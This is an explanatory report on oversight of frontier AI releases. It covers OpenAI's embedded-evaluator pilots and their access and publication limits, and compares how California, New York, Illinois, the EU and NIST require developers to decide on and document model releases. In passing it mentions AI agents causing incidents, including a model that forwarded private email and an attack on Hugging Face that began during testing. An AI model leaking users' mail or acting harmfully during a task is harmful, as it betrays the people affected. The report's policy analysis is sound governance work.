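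OpenAI employees whom the company has not approved in advance can contact Apollo's assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A nervous tester is unlikely to come forward on those terms. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits are reasonable, since Slack messages may contain customers' secrets and employees' private information, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI must be involved before an employee can discuss a concern with the assessors.

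In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom he describes as recently fired by OpenAI. Balesni recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and writes that "Nobody had a good answer". The three researchers may be bitter about how they left, but their complaint matches what the assessors and OpenAI have disclosed. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

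OpenAI also has some control over what the public will read. In September it asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In the pilots it can request redactions of confidential information, although in Apollo's case it cannot do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company.

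Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which include any model the company decides not to release. The public could therefore read independent assessments only of models OpenAI approved. If a pilot like this had covered GPT-6.1 Astra, only OpenAI and the board's committee would have seen Transluce's findings. Outsiders could not check whether the company refuses the right models, or whether a model it approved was any safer than one it held back.

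OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. According to OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes, Transluce would then get "information on how evaluation results inform model release decisions". They have not yet agreed on the details.

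## What laws and standards require developers to decide and write down

Three American states and the European Union now have rules on how developers of the most powerful AI models should manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet some of these rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Legislators copied much of its wording into New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

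Two American instruments are purely voluntary: a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

| Text | Must the developer decide before release? | Does internal use count? | What must the developer write? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Only indirectly, through its own framework | Yes, if it is extensive | A framework, a report at each release, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The public, except that the internal-use summaries go only to the government |
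| Illinois's SB 315 | Only indirectly, through its own framework | Yes, if it is extensive | The same three documents, while an outside auditor writes a yearly report | The public can read the audit report with redactions, but not the internal-use summaries |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | A framework with criteria for acceptable risk, and a Model Report | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
| NIST framework | Yes, if it chooses to follow the framework | Yes | The risks that remain after safeguards | Anyone the developer chooses to show |

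### A decision that the state laws take for granted

The main duties in all three states fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires such a developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".

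California's legislators evidently expected somebody to make the go or no-go decision, but they did not require a named person to make it, a real option to refuse, or a record of the outcome. A developer can promise all of these in its framework, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer breaks that promise. A promise that senior staff will consider the test results is much harder to break, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

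The developer can also change the framework. It has 30 days to publish a material modification and the reasons for it, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification". A company might drop a sign-off rule, release a model the next week and publish the change and its reasons the week after, although the state could argue that the old framework still applied until the company published the new one.

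SB 53 is firmer about timing and requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement by the time it deploys a new model. The developer can include these in a system card, but a card published months after launch, as OpenAI's was for GPT-4o, would not meet the requirement.

Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a harder case. Under the law, giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Google could argue that its release fit this exception because it had said it wanted feedback to improve the model. That argument looks weak once anyone with a free account can use the model, but the law sets no limit on the size of a trial.

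The required report also need not include who approved the release, what else they considered or who objected. The only records these provisions require a developer to keep are the unredacted versions of what it publishes, which it must keep for five years. A developer could meet that requirement and still have no minutes of the meeting at which it approved a model.

The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A company could use a model internally for most of a quarter before the state learned of the risks. The attack on Hugging Face took only days and began during testing. Since the law does not define "extensive use", a developer could argue that an experiment doesn't count.

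An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that legislators' demands for stronger rules had conflicted with pressure from the technology industry. The final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New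 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's phrase about the decision to deploy, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles that decision. It also creates an office that can write further rules on reporting and publication. Those rules could perhaps require developers to report who approved each release, which would fill the largest gap in California's law.

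A large developer must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three people to contact. Illinois has a similar requirement from 2027. Neither state's statement covers whether the developer's models are safe.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the duties to have a framework and an audit begin in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, so a developer that hardly uses them can comply by saying so.

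Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the law's requirements and the reason for it, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior people the power to carry them out.

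An auditor checking whether staff reviewed the safeguards as part of a decision to deploy needs evidence that a decision was made and when. A company can quickly provide a dated log, but if it decided informally in a meeting and kept no record, it will have to rely on people's memories. Illinois therefore gives developers a practical reason to keep decision logs, though it doesn't require them.

The auditor checks compliance, not whether a model is safe, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. The developer may also stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. Because audits are yearly, the auditor may not review a bad decision until many months after the release. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the findings should still be available after the people who made the decision have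 left.

California and Illinois also let some objections bypass middle managers. A large developer must let employees who manage the risk of critical incidents report dangers anonymously. It must tell those who report each month what it has done, and show their reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The tester whose model forwarded private mail might have trouble using this channel, because it covers catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, and three leaked emails don't suggest a catastrophe. If her launch is two weeks away, a quarterly report to directors may also arrive too late.

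### Europe asks how the developer decided

The EU Code's safety chapter is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, according to a statement by the chapter's drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

Signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and then "deciding whether or not to proceed" with a model's development, release or use, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That is very close to a go or no-go decision. Because the commitment covers development, it also applies to the training and testing that California's wording may miss.

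*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to define tiers of risk in its framework and describe the safeguards each tier would need. The developer then identifies and analyses a model's risks and determines whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, so it can't write the criteria on the day of release, but it can still write them after seeing the test results.

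Before the release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. In it, the developer justifies accepting the remaining risks, names the conditions that would undermine that justification, and describes how it decided to proceed. None of the three state laws expressly requires a description of how the developer decided. The report does not have to include dissenting opinions, and the AI Office does not have to approve it before the model is released. The public normally won't see the full report.

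### Two voluntary texts

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the most explicit about the go or no-go decision. Organisations following it should determine whether an AI system's "development or deployment should proceed" and document the remaining risks. Nobody checks whether they do, but the framework may have some indirect legal force through SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards and forbids misleading statements about their own compliance. A developer that claimed to follow NIST's framework but ignored it might be breaking that rule.

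Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which followed a summer of incidents with AI agents. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these is a decision about a particular release, though a board committee with enough authority could insist on making one. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

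### A released model gets access to email

Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by all these rules lets a released model read and send customers' email, as the invented company did, without retraining the model. Does anyone have to make and record a new decision?

SB 53 probably does not require a new report when a developer adds a new tool, such as access to mail, to a model it has already deployed. The law requires one only for a "substantially modified version", and each developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The definition of a frontier model counts the computing used for fine-tuning and "other material modifications", which suggests that the legislators were thinking of changes to the model itself. A lawyer could argue, though, that access to mail makes the model substantially different in use. If the developer's framework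 lists new tools as a trigger, the developer must follow its own rule. Even then, the law requires a summary of the assessment but no record of who approved the change.

The answer in New York is the same unless the new office writes a rule about tools. Starting in 2028, an auditor in Illinois could check whether the developer applied its own definition consistently and could recommend a better one.

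Under the EU Code, a developer must write a new justification if a change materially undermines the old one, and the Code lists access to additional tools as one way that can happen. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment first. Developers must also run lighter tests at set trigger points, which they may define by a model's "affordances", meaning what it can do in its surroundings. It is unclear what counts as "materially" undermining a justification. Permission to pay bills would probably qualify, but permission to read a calendar might not, and the developer makes the first judgement. The Code is also about risks on a very large scale, so a developer could argue that leaks of private mail are a matter for privacy law.

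NIST's framework covers whole AI systems, including their tools, so a company that followed it would reconsider whether to proceed when a system's tools changed. OpenAI has a written list of conditions that would undermine an approval. If that list mentions tools, it could also determine whether such a change requires a new decision for OpenAI's own models.

### Better decisions or more paperwork?

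Sceptics can point out that a developer satisfies most of these rules by describing what it already does. Its lawyers will write the description and remove any commitment specific enough to break. Filling in or signing a form can also achieve little, as Ontario's surgical checklists and the signed approval for Challenger's launch suggest. Safety staff who spend a week summarising their tests for three states and the AI Office have a week less for testing. A maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and a much smaller share for the biggest.

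The case for these duties is that a deadline for a document forces somebody to do the work behind it. For example, a company can't truthfully summarise an assessment at launch if it hasn't finished one. In Lerner and Tetlock's review, a well-informed audience made people think more critically. An auditor who asks how a company decided could have the same effect, at least if the company expects the questions beforehand. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, argues that the EU Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" and could improve them (CSET). If so, signatories will have to do more than describe their existing practices.

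US environmental law has had a similar requirement since 1970. Federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement before major projects, but they may still approve a harmful project. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of two agencies, the political scientist Serge Taylor argued that the statements could change projects when an agency had its own environmental specialists and outsiders could challenge its analysis, in court if necessary. Frontier model developers usually have comparable specialists, but outsiders have much less power to challenge their analysis, because only state officials can seek or impose penalties under the three state laws and much of the evidence is confidential.

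The paperwork objection is therefore stronger against California's release reports than against Illinois's audits, because an outside auditor will at least read the documents behind the summary. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), expects the three laws to work as a national standard because developers release the same models across the country. An audit in one state could then affect releases everywhere.

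### Enforcement up to December 2026

Authorities have had little time to enforce these requirements. New York's law and the first Illinois duties start in January 2027. The AI Act allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The best-known accusation under SB 53 is the Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which no court has tested. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on nuisance and unfair-competition law rather than SB 53, possibly because the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, and SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a financial penalty.
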